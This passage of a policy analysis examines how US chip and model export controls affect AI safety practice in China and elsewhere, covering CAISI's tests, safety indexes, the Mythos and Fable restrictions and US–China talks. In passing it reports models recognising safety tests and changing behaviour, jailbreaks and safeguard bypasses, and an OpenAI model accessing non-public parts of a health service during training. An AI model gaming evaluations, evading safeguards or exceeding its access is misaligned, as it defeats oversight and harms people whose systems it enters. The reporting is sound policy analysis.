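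CAISI's results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, are more mixed. CAISI gave the model 30 clearly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It refused most, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of 31 public attacks hijacked an agent built on it.

But GLM-5.2 never refused in 10 longer tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The instructions for these tasks did not sound malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones.

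Some models developed outside China also have low refusal rates. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that on one set of harmful biological questions, only 15% of frontier models refused more than four-fifths of the time, while 35% refused less than a fifth of the time.

Models may also behave better in tests than in use. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models could recognise a safety test and change their behaviour. American models can do this too, so all these scores are less reliable, and neither side clearly benefits.

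Chinese developers also work under rules that their American competitors do not face. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits them with stronger accountability than Western companies on some measures, because Chinese regulations require them to label AI content and report incidents. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to look for severe threats in their models, disclose what the models can do and set up internal structures for safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that these promises closely resemble those made by companies at a summit in Seoul earlier in 2024. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to sign the commitments at that summit.

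China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against taking the Chinese pledge as a sign that China worries about the same dangers as the West. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, gives some support to this warning. It reports that Chinese regulators still think of safety mainly as information security and content control, and that laboratories treat safety as a legal obligation and give little priority to the possibility of losing control of AI. *AI Safety in China #24*, a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes a state think tank's similar finding that Chinese tests concentrate on whether models comply with the country's laws, policies and values, while foreign tests give more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

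Chinese institutions have paid more attention to catastrophic risks during 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed testing body added frontier risks to its safety benchmark and that the main standards organisation set up a group for AI safety. Later issues describe warnings from China's AI regulator about loss of control and biological risks, and a new version of the national safety framework. Z.ai released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for cyberattacks, and ByteDance created a safety department. These announcements show that safety is getting more attention, but only tests like CAISI's can show whether the models have become harder to misuse.

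### Whether exclusion explains the difference

Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts blame the US controls for weak safety practice. They argue that a laboratory short of chips has fewer to spare for testing and is more likely to cut corners. They told him that if Washington really cared about safety, it would let China have more computing power. The explanation is plausible, but people who want more chips have an obvious reason to offer it.

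One way to check this is to look at developers that are behind the leaders but can buy as many chips as they can afford. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) allows a rough comparison. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to June 2026. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

| Company | Country | Faces US chip controls | Overall score | Testing for dangerous capabilities and other risks | Current harms |
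|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | No | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | US | No | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | No | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | US | No | 1.32 | D+ | D− |
| Z.ai | China | Yes | 0.88 | F | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | Yes | 0.87 | F | C− |
| xAI | US | No | 0.65 | D− | F |
| DeepSeek | China | Yes | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | No | 0.33 | F | F |

The three Chinese companies average 0.74 for safety practice. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which trail the leaders without facing chip controls, average 0.77. The top three companies average 2.32. Companies that trail the leaders therefore tend to have weaker safety practice, whether or not they can buy chips freely. A shortage of computing power cannot explain xAI's failing grade, because the company has some of the world's largest data centres.

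The grades for particular areas suggest that national rules matter more. Chinese companies do better than the other three on current harms, a category that includes results on standard safety tests and privacy protection, but worse than Meta and xAI on testing for dangerous capabilities. One would expect this pattern where the government regulates content strictly and has only recently turned to catastrophic risks. The Future of Life Institute itself says that the Chinese ratings largely reflect the regulatory environment.

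The low grades for testing are also consistent with the claim that Chinese laboratories lack the chips for it. But Mistral, which faces no chip controls, received the same grade, and six companies are too few to separate the two explanations. Companies also score higher on the index for publishing documents and answering questions. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to complete the survey, so the panel may have missed some of what the other Chinese companies do in private.

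The comparison does not rule out that exclusion weakens safety practice indirectly. If companies neglect safety because they are behind, and exclusion keeps Chinese companies behind, then exclusion contributes to their weak practice. However, a smaller staff or less money could explain both why they are behind and why they neglect safety. A company with few researchers may build weaker models and also have nobody to study their dangers.

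Safety practice before the controls offers little basis for comparison. According to *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, many Chinese laboratories published AI ethics principles from 2018 onwards, but these were general and did not specifically address the most advanced models. The laboratories took a passive approach to governing severe risks, and the evaluations they described in 2023 mainly covered matters such as truthfulness. Weak attention to catastrophic risk in China therefore began before the controls could have caused it. American companies had hardly started on such work either, and published most of their frameworks for dangerous capabilities in 2023 or later. The earlier record therefore does not show whether Chinese companies would have followed them sooner without exclusion.

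CAISI found much stronger safeguards in the Chinese model GLM-5.2 than in DeepSeek's R1-0528, which it had tested less than a year earlier. Export controls remained in force during that time, which suggests that exclusion does not prevent progress on safety. However, the two models come from different companies, so the improvement may partly reflect Z.ai's greater interest in safety.

Beijing might also relax its rules to help Chinese companies catch up. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that a draft Chinese regulation on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence in advance. The final version of July 2023 dropped this requirement but kept security assessments and strict content rules. That month, China's ambassador to the United Nations accused "a certain developed country" of obstructing the technological development of others.

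The timing suggests that exclusion may have influenced the regulation, but Abiri warns that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. A government that wanted a large AI industry would have had good reason to drop the licences anyway. The new standards and warnings of 2026 also suggest a move towards more regulation, even though the controls have lasted four years.

The restrictions on remote computing that took effect in November 2026 could provide better evidence on whether exclusion makes developers careless. That claim will have much stronger support if Moonshot and Z.ai publish fewer tests or release models with weaker safeguards as they lose rented chips, while companies such as Mistral do not.

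### Open weights and secrecy

Many Chinese companies published their best models for anyone to download during the first years of the controls, even though an excluded developer has reason to hide its progress. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the think tank CNAS, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable systems with open weights. Open weights let outsiders examine a finished model unusually closely. CAISI could download the weights of DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models and test them on its own servers without asking either company.

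Publishing the weights also makes misuse easier. Users who run a model themselves can remove its refusals, so CAISI's results show only how easily someone could misuse it with clever prompts. The developer cannot monitor those users or withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. An agreement on AI safety would have to address both this risk and the benefit of open release to outside scrutiny.

Outsiders can learn nothing from a model's published weights about the stronger models a company has not released, and little about how the published model was trained. Exclusion clearly encourages developers to conceal which chips they use, because a company that admits to using smuggled hardware puts its supply at risk. Anthropic cites reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on American chips that are banned from sale to China. It also mentions that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the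 server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. So the controls seem to have made Chinese developers more secretive about their inputs, though many of their models remain open.

That openness may now be declining. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories seem to be keeping their best models proprietary. Leaders of these laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to do so, and described Alibaba's more closed approach as a business decision. They have a commercial motive, because general-purpose text models earn little in China and a growing share of revenue comes from foreign customers. It is harder to charge those customers for access to a company's best model if the company also gives it away.

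The Chinese government may also have security reasons for restricting models. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that it was considering export controls on the most advanced models. Graylin and colleagues suggest that the laboratories may not have known about the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or it may have been narrower than a general move to closed weights. By late October China had introduced new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI described as "not the end of open weight".

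If Beijing is copying Washington's restrictions, exclusion has helped make Chinese AI less open. But major developers in general now disclose less. Their average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40, according to a Fudan University review of the 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. American companies also keep their best models closed, though they face no foreign embargo, so commercial competition is probably the more important cause.

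A move to closed models has mixed effects on safety. A company that keeps its weights private can filter requests, block dangerous users and correct mistakes. But outsiders would need its permission to examine the model properly, and an excluded company has little reason to give that permission to an American government agency.

### What safety costs in money and time

Leaders can do safety work without falling behind only if their lead is longer than the delay the work causes. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, estimates the cost of testing. Alexander puts the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profit groups that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. He supposes that a large company, which pays higher salaries, might spend $25 million on similar work. He estimates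 that training GPT-6 would cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to the cost.

People at AI laboratories told Alexander that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of around 1% of training costs. He allows another 1% for stricter requirements, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Although these figures are informal and Alexander favours safety regulation, the estimates would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion.

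He also estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, which can be used to calculate roughly how much safety work delays a developer. If *T* is the length of that lead and a developer gives up a fraction *f* of its computing power for safety, the delay is *T* × log₁₀(1/(1 − *f*)). Giving up 2% would delay the developer by three to six days, and giving up 20% by about five to ten weeks.

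OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured on research into controlling very capable AI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites a report that OpenAI never kept this promise, and the company disbanded the team responsible for the research in 2024. By the calculation above, even a commitment of that size would use up only part of the current American lead of several months, so China's closeness is not a sufficient reason for American companies to neglect safety research.

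This calculation leaves out the time needed to fix a problem. Testing a model may take weeks, but if testers find that it deceives its users or evades control, nobody knows how long a fix will take, and a two-year lead might be too short. Anthropic's case for a longer lead is therefore strongest if developers expect to find serious faults and pause to fix them.

Tests also take up a larger share of a small company's budget. The same $25 million would equal a tenth of a $250 million training budget. This partly supports the Chinese laboratories' complaint and may also help explain Mistral's low grades. A coalition could address this burden cheaply by paying for tests or sharing the methods, without supplying training chips.

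### Whether the leaders spend their lead on safety

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is good evidence that a lead in AI can help safety. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic released it only to selected partners in April 2026, then released a successor with stronger safeguards to the public in June. According to Anthropic, Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in April than in all of 2025.

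If a Chinese developer had published the weights of a similar model that spring, restricting Mythos would have achieved much less. GLM-5.2, probably the best open-weight model when it came out in June, scored 21% on a test of building software attacks, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. The gap thus gave defenders time to prepare. Anthropic used its lead to delay a public release, but it kept developing stronger models and had the successor ready about two months later.

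Companies have become less willing to promise to stop development. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the commitment to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models become more capable. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models come close to agreed danger levels. Some of the companies cite what their competitors might do as a reason.

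These changes came when Chinese models were only a few months behind, and they fit Anthropic's claim that competition weakens safety. But they fit competition among American companies equally well. In CAISI's test of building software attacks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 38%, both almost twice GLM-5.2's score. Each company's nearest competitor is American, and a longer lead over China would not remove the pressure from that competitor.

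By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had said they supported the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that these offers depend on companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together on terms that outsiders can check. None of the companies would go first, so the leaders are not offering to use up their lead over China by slowing down on their own. A coalition that wanted such a pause would need China's agreement, which exclusion alone cannot secure.

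Governments could make the leaders slow down, but American politicians and companies often cite China to argue against regulation. Abiri calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with European-style rules. That year, OpenAI told the US government that state regulations might undermine national security, and proposed voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google asked for a federal law that would override state rules on frontier models. The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it did not become law.

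Abiri's examples support Anthropic's view that fear of a rival discourages regulation, but they give less support to the idea that a longer lead would remove the fear. In 2018, years before the chip controls, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A company that wants to avoid regulation can say that China is catching up if the gap is small, or that new rules would waste the US lead if the gap is large.

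Some advocates of racing expect a leader to behave more responsibly. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending more time on alignment, the work of making AI act as its developers intend. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this assumes the American government wants to use its lead this way. They see little sign of that in the Trump administration, which has made global AI dominance its goal.

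A government can combine exclusion with strict safety rules at home, but exclusion does not commit it to doing so. The Biden administration introduced the chip controls and also issued an executive order on AI safety. The Trump administration withdrew the order and loosened some of the chip controls. Alexander likewise notes that David Sacks, who opposed safety regulation as a White House adviser, also worked to weaken the export controls. These combinations are not what one might expect from a state that wants to win a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also observe that such a state has two priorities, to avoid slowing itself down, which could lead it to oppose safety rules, and to slow its competitors, which is the purpose of exclusion.

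In September 2026 the White House reached a voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that companies that train and deploy frontier models should monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including the risk that a model breaks into other computer systems. An internal team should check these controls, an independent outside auditor should review them, and a board committee should oversee the process. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

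The accord shows that American companies will accept some safety measures while China is only months behind. But if Alexander's estimates are roughly right, audits and internal checks delay them only slightly. The accord creates no legal requirements, and President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord therefore does not show whether the leaders would accept a rule that used up much of their lead.

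## Exclusion of third countries and denial of finished models

Chip controls aimed at one country tend to spread to others. In 2023 the United States extended its controls to parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

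Most third countries are not rivals of the United States, and many would rather buy or rent AI than build it. If they cannot rely on access to it, they may start national programmes, which would increase the number of independent developers. They may also turn to a supplier outside the coalition. That would not add a developer, but the coalition would have less influence over how these countries use AI.

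### The tiered chip rule

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration announced a rule covering chip exports to nearly every country. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries with capped imports.

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | Almost unlimited |
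| Middle group | India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland | 50,000 H100-equivalents per country from 2025 to 2027, or 100,000 with a government agreement |
| States under US arms embargoes | China, Russia | None, as before |

A company in one of the middle group of countries could also buy about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a licence. Data centre operators that met strict security standards had separate allowances, but they still could not build the largest data centres in most of these countries.

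Under the caps, a country could still have developed a capable model. If each H100 performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second, about 40% of its peak, then 50,000 of them could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3.1 in about two days. A country would have to connect all its chips to do this, and it would want many of them for other uses. The rule mainly restricted frontier projects, which it aimed to keep in the United States and a few allied countries. If it had worked as intended, it would have limited the number of frontier developers.

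The rule was closer to conditional exclusion than the controls on China are, because it set terms on which a country or company could get more chips. But the terms had little to do with how carefully anyone developed AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* lists ownership, cybersecurity, supply chain and staffing requirements for data centre operators. The rule mentioned no way for a country to join the favoured group. The Carnegie Endowment thought a clearer path into the group would give Washington more leverage and weaken the impression that it wanted to exclude poorer countries permanently.

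India and Israel were among the partners that complained about the rule. The Trump administration dropped it on 13 May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal and a replacement. One stated reason was that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The announcement also promised guidance on the risks of using Huawei's AI chips, so Washington was already worried that buyers might turn to Huawei.

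Because the government withdrew the rule before the caps could bind, nobody knows whether the capped countries would have accepted them, bought from Huawei or started programmes of their own. The countries' complaints show that the rule strained diplomatic relations, but they are weak evidence of what those countries would have done. The Carnegie Endowment expected a stricter policy that also limited close allies to do more damage. Japan and the Netherlands might then stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment, and other countries would have a strong reason to support Chinese chipmakers. A coalition that excludes too many states could therefore lose the partners it needs to keep chipmaking tools from its main rival.

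### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic, rather than the government, first restricted access to Mythos Preview, the model that could find and exploit unknown software flaws. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. More than 40 other organisations had access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

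A representative of a Chinese think tank, however, asked Anthropic for access to Mythos that spring and the company refused on the spot, according to a New York Times report summarised in The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*. The refusal fits Anthropic's general policy of not offering any of its models in China. In August, Stan (2026) reported in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* that Chinese officials privately feared the model could become an offensive cyber weapon.

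On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order covered the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

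The government did not publish its letter, but Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reported that the letter required a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country. An official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, and that the model had to stay restricted until the government had strengthened its own defences.

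The Commerce Department let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and faster warnings about misuse. The order lasted only 18 days, but for foreign governments it was an unconditional exclusion, because they had no part in these terms and could not have ended it by changing how they developed or regulated AI.

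### Attackers and defenders

The main argument for withholding a model like Mythos is that it gives defenders time. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair it or exploit it, so an early public release would have helped criminals before software companies could fix their products. In June, Anthropic expected other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. By then, its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Repairs to shared software also protect people who never had access to the model. A Chinese hospital that runs Linux benefits as much as an American one if it installs the update.

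How much denial achieves depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two ways to decide when to control a model. A government can control only models that add to what an adversary can already do, because controlling a widely available capability burdens companies and allies without denying much to anyone. Or it can control any model that has a dangerous capability. Hoefer thinks critics underrate this broader approach, because nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, and proof that it is new may come too late.

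The case for controlling Fable 5 was weak on the narrower test. The government acted after Amazon researchers bypassed the model's safeguards and used it to find several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had a stake in this result, but other researchers can check it because most of the models are public.

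Mythos is different because it has fewer safeguards and fewer models match its full abilities. James Lewis, writing for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that withholding it from China achieved little either. He says at least four other countries have hacking capabilities close to those of the United States, and China has announced two or three programmes with similar effects to Mythos. But in government tests of hacking, GLM-5.2 and later Kimi K3 were well behind the best American models. Restricting Mythos in the spring therefore probably denied attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere.

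Restricting access to Mythos Preview also denied it to most defenders. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview after the June expansion, which is no more than about 0.1% of that number. Most defenders in the United States went without it too, so exclusion by nationality explains only part of the shortage. That exclusion matters most for software used mainly in an excluded country, because nobody with access is likely to examine it.

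The June order served defenders poorly. For two weeks it kept Mythos 5 even from the American organisations that were using it to repair software, though it did not cover the older Mythos Preview. Selecting users by what they protect, as Glasswing did, can keep a model from most attackers and still help defenders in other countries. In October Anthropic extended this approach with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals.

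A rival state is harder to accommodate, since a model that helps its security agencies defend networks would also help them attack. A coalition could instead keep the model and share the flaws it finds. Anthropic already reports flaws to software maintainers, and it could do the same for widely used Chinese programs. But Beijing would have to trust that Americans were reporting every serious flaw and not saving some for their own spies. Officials who already see Mythos as a potential weapon might not believe that.

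### Whether other countries turned away

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the June order showed foreign governments and companies that depending on American AI is risky. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the order, and Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. Graylin and Rosenwasser see both releases as responses to the order. The marketing may have been a response, but the developers could hardly have built the models in a day or two.

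As broader evidence, they cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many companies' models, in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think also build on Qwen. This adoption is real, but the order did not cause it. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Chinese companies already had the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week of the order, which came on a Friday evening.

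Price is a simpler explanation. DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens (roughly, word fragments), while Fable 5 cost $50, about 14 times as much. OpenRouter's figures also leave out customers who buy directly from American companies. A better test of the order's effect would compare how foreign and American customers changed suppliers after 12 June, since both faced the same price difference.

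Some customers looked for non-Chinese alternatives. Japan, whose institutions had access to Mythos through Glasswing, suggested it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity, which would leave it just as exposed to US export controls. The Tokyo company Sakana launched a product that it advertised as free of that risk. But Constantin (2026) explains in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that the product coordinates several existing models, so it is only as reliable as access to those models.

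There is less evidence that third countries are switching to Chinese chips. Lewis mentions their low price but gives no sales figures, and Huawei cannot make enough chips even for China. For now, a country that wants to avoid American control can download a Chinese model much more easily than it can equip a large data centre without American chips. Switching to a Chinese model may still raise risk, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards.

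Exclusion also makes a later offer of conditional access less attractive. If the excluded state has no other supplier, the offer is worth *pV*, where *V* is the value of the coalition's inputs and *p* is the chance of receiving them. If another supplier already provides inputs worth *W*, the offer is worth only *p*(*V* − *W*). With *V* at 100, *p* at 0.9 and no other supplier, the offer is worth 90. If open models provide inputs worth 60 and a sudden cut-off lowers *p* to 0.6, it is worth 24. These numbers are invented, but they show how an unreliable supplier can lose most of its leverage while its products are still the best.

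Middle powers, meaning wealthy or influential countries other than the United States and China, have also discussed developing frontier AI together. Most of what exists so far is agreements:

- **Canada and Germany** signed a declaration of intent on AI and launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026).
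- **Cohere and Aleph Alpha**, a Canadian and a German AI company, announced a partnership in April, which Fortune (2026) described as part of a wider effort to offer alternatives to American and Chinese technology.
- **South Korea** started a state-backed competition to develop Korean-language models, as Gordon reports.

The Canadian and German agreements came before the June order, so they cannot be reactions to it. They may reflect earlier doubts about the United States, but governments also want local jobs and models that work well in their own languages. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls the debate about building frontier AI outside the two leading countries "unserious" because supporters of the idea have not faced its cost or the likelihood of American pressure. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that countries such as Britain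 and Canada will not win the race to build larger models and should concentrate on using AI well.

Many of these countries are also moving closer to the United States. Brookings reports that the European Union joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, in late June 2026, around the time the Commerce Department was lifting the Fable order. The initiative has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea, and middle powers have not built a comparable framework. Exclusion has therefore not yet produced a new frontier developer among them. If it does, a joint project would add fewer competitors than separate national programmes, and its members would need common rules, which could include safety standards.

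## Exclusion and the record of US–China talks on AI safety

Safety rules that cover all the most capable developers will need China's agreement, and critics of the US controls argue that exclusion makes that agreement harder to get. A government that cannot buy chips may refuse to discuss safety with the government withholding them, or may use every meeting to ask for the chips. Washington has both tightened and loosened its controls since 2024, and the two governments have occasionally discussed AI, which allows a rough check of this argument.

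| Period | Restrictions and disputes | Government contact on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | US chip controls in force since 2022, tightened in 2023 | Talks in Geneva |
| November–December 2024 | US restricts high-bandwidth memory | Agreement that humans will decide on any use of nuclear weapons |
| January–March 2025 | US blacklists Zhipu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | No formal talks |
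| August 2025–January 2026 | US approves sales of H20 chips, then opens the way for H200s | No formal talks |
| May 2026 | US clarifies that Chinese subsidiaries abroad need licences for advanced chips | Leaders discuss AI in Beijing and plan a dialogue |
| June–September 2026 | US suspends foreign access to Fable 5 for 18 days and accuses Chinese developers of distillation | Talks in September, then agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
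| October 2026 | China proposes export controls on 23 AI technologies | Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety |
| November 2026 | US restricts remote computing | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen |

### From Geneva to Beijing

Chris McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that for the Geneva talks the United States sent technical experts, who outlined the greatest shared risks, while China sent diplomats, who complained about the chip controls. McGuire favours tighter controls, and his account supports that position. But China's foreign ministry corroborated part of the account, saying after the meeting that its delegation had protested against American restrictions.

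The controls took up part of the Geneva meeting, which was about safety, so the meeting gives the critics some support. But the two countries still met 19 months after the controls began, and six months later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this agreement sensible but thinks nuclear weapons are probably the only such case, because neither country would willingly give up the advantages of AI elsewhere in its armed forces. The pledge also did nothing to slow China's AI development, so it is weak evidence of whether China would accept limits that did.

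The next formal talks came 28 months after Geneva. In between, the United States changed presidents and both tightened and loosened its export controls. The Trump administration approved sales of the H20 and later the H200, but neither decision led quickly to formal talks. China turned the H200s away at customs before the Beijing summit in May, so it does not seem to have valued the concession highly, though the decision arguably helped make the summit possible.

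At that summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He wanted a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to the news site Domino Theory. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue the following week but described its purpose much more broadly, as helping AI contribute to human progress and the common welfare.

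### The September agreement

US–China relations over AI were poor that summer. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users' access to its newest models, and in July the release of Kimi K3 renewed American accusations that Chinese companies had copied US models. If denying access and making public accusations were enough to stop the two governments from talking, the plan made in Beijing should have collapsed then.

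Reuters reported on 4 September that the two governments were preparing to discuss AI safety risks in mid-September, with Bessent leading for the United States. These would be the first formal talks on AI in Trump's second term. They took place during a round of trade negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which called the wider consultations candid and constructive. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security.

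Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments then published nearly identical summaries of their agreement, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The two sides agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange in or by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The most visible difference between the summaries was that the White House called the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while China's State Council called it AI.

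*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. That was still true in mid-November, when *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. It cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that, without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

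A recent accident shows why the reporting threshold matters. During an internal training exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model accessed non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If a similar model had entered a Chinese government system, American officials would have had to decide whether an unintended intrusion that exposed no patient records was serious enough to report. If Chinese officials had discovered it first, they might have assumed that an American agency was responsible.

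The American side also limited what the dialogue could become. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

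China had until then called for broader cooperation through the United Nations, including ethical guidelines and procedures to keep AI under human control. On 28 September, a foreign journalist asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China was moving towards the narrower American approach. According to the Russian news agency Sputnik, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that the UN should remain the main channel for global AI governance. He added that China was willing to keep talking to the United States through the new dialogue. Xinhua reports that he described the dialogue as part of building a stable relationship between the two countries. China had apparently accepted the American agenda for the bilateral talks while keeping its own agenda for talks with other countries.

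### The November meeting in Shenzhen

Both governments added restrictions before they next met. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in a wider list that also covered biomedicine and solar power, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department published its rule on remote computing. The following day, Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) carried a statement in which China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted.

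Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. Bessent said that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he considered this one of the trip's main achievements.

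China's account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military use. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought at least minimal guardrails would be good. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed any global regulation that could stifle AI at the regional summit the same day.

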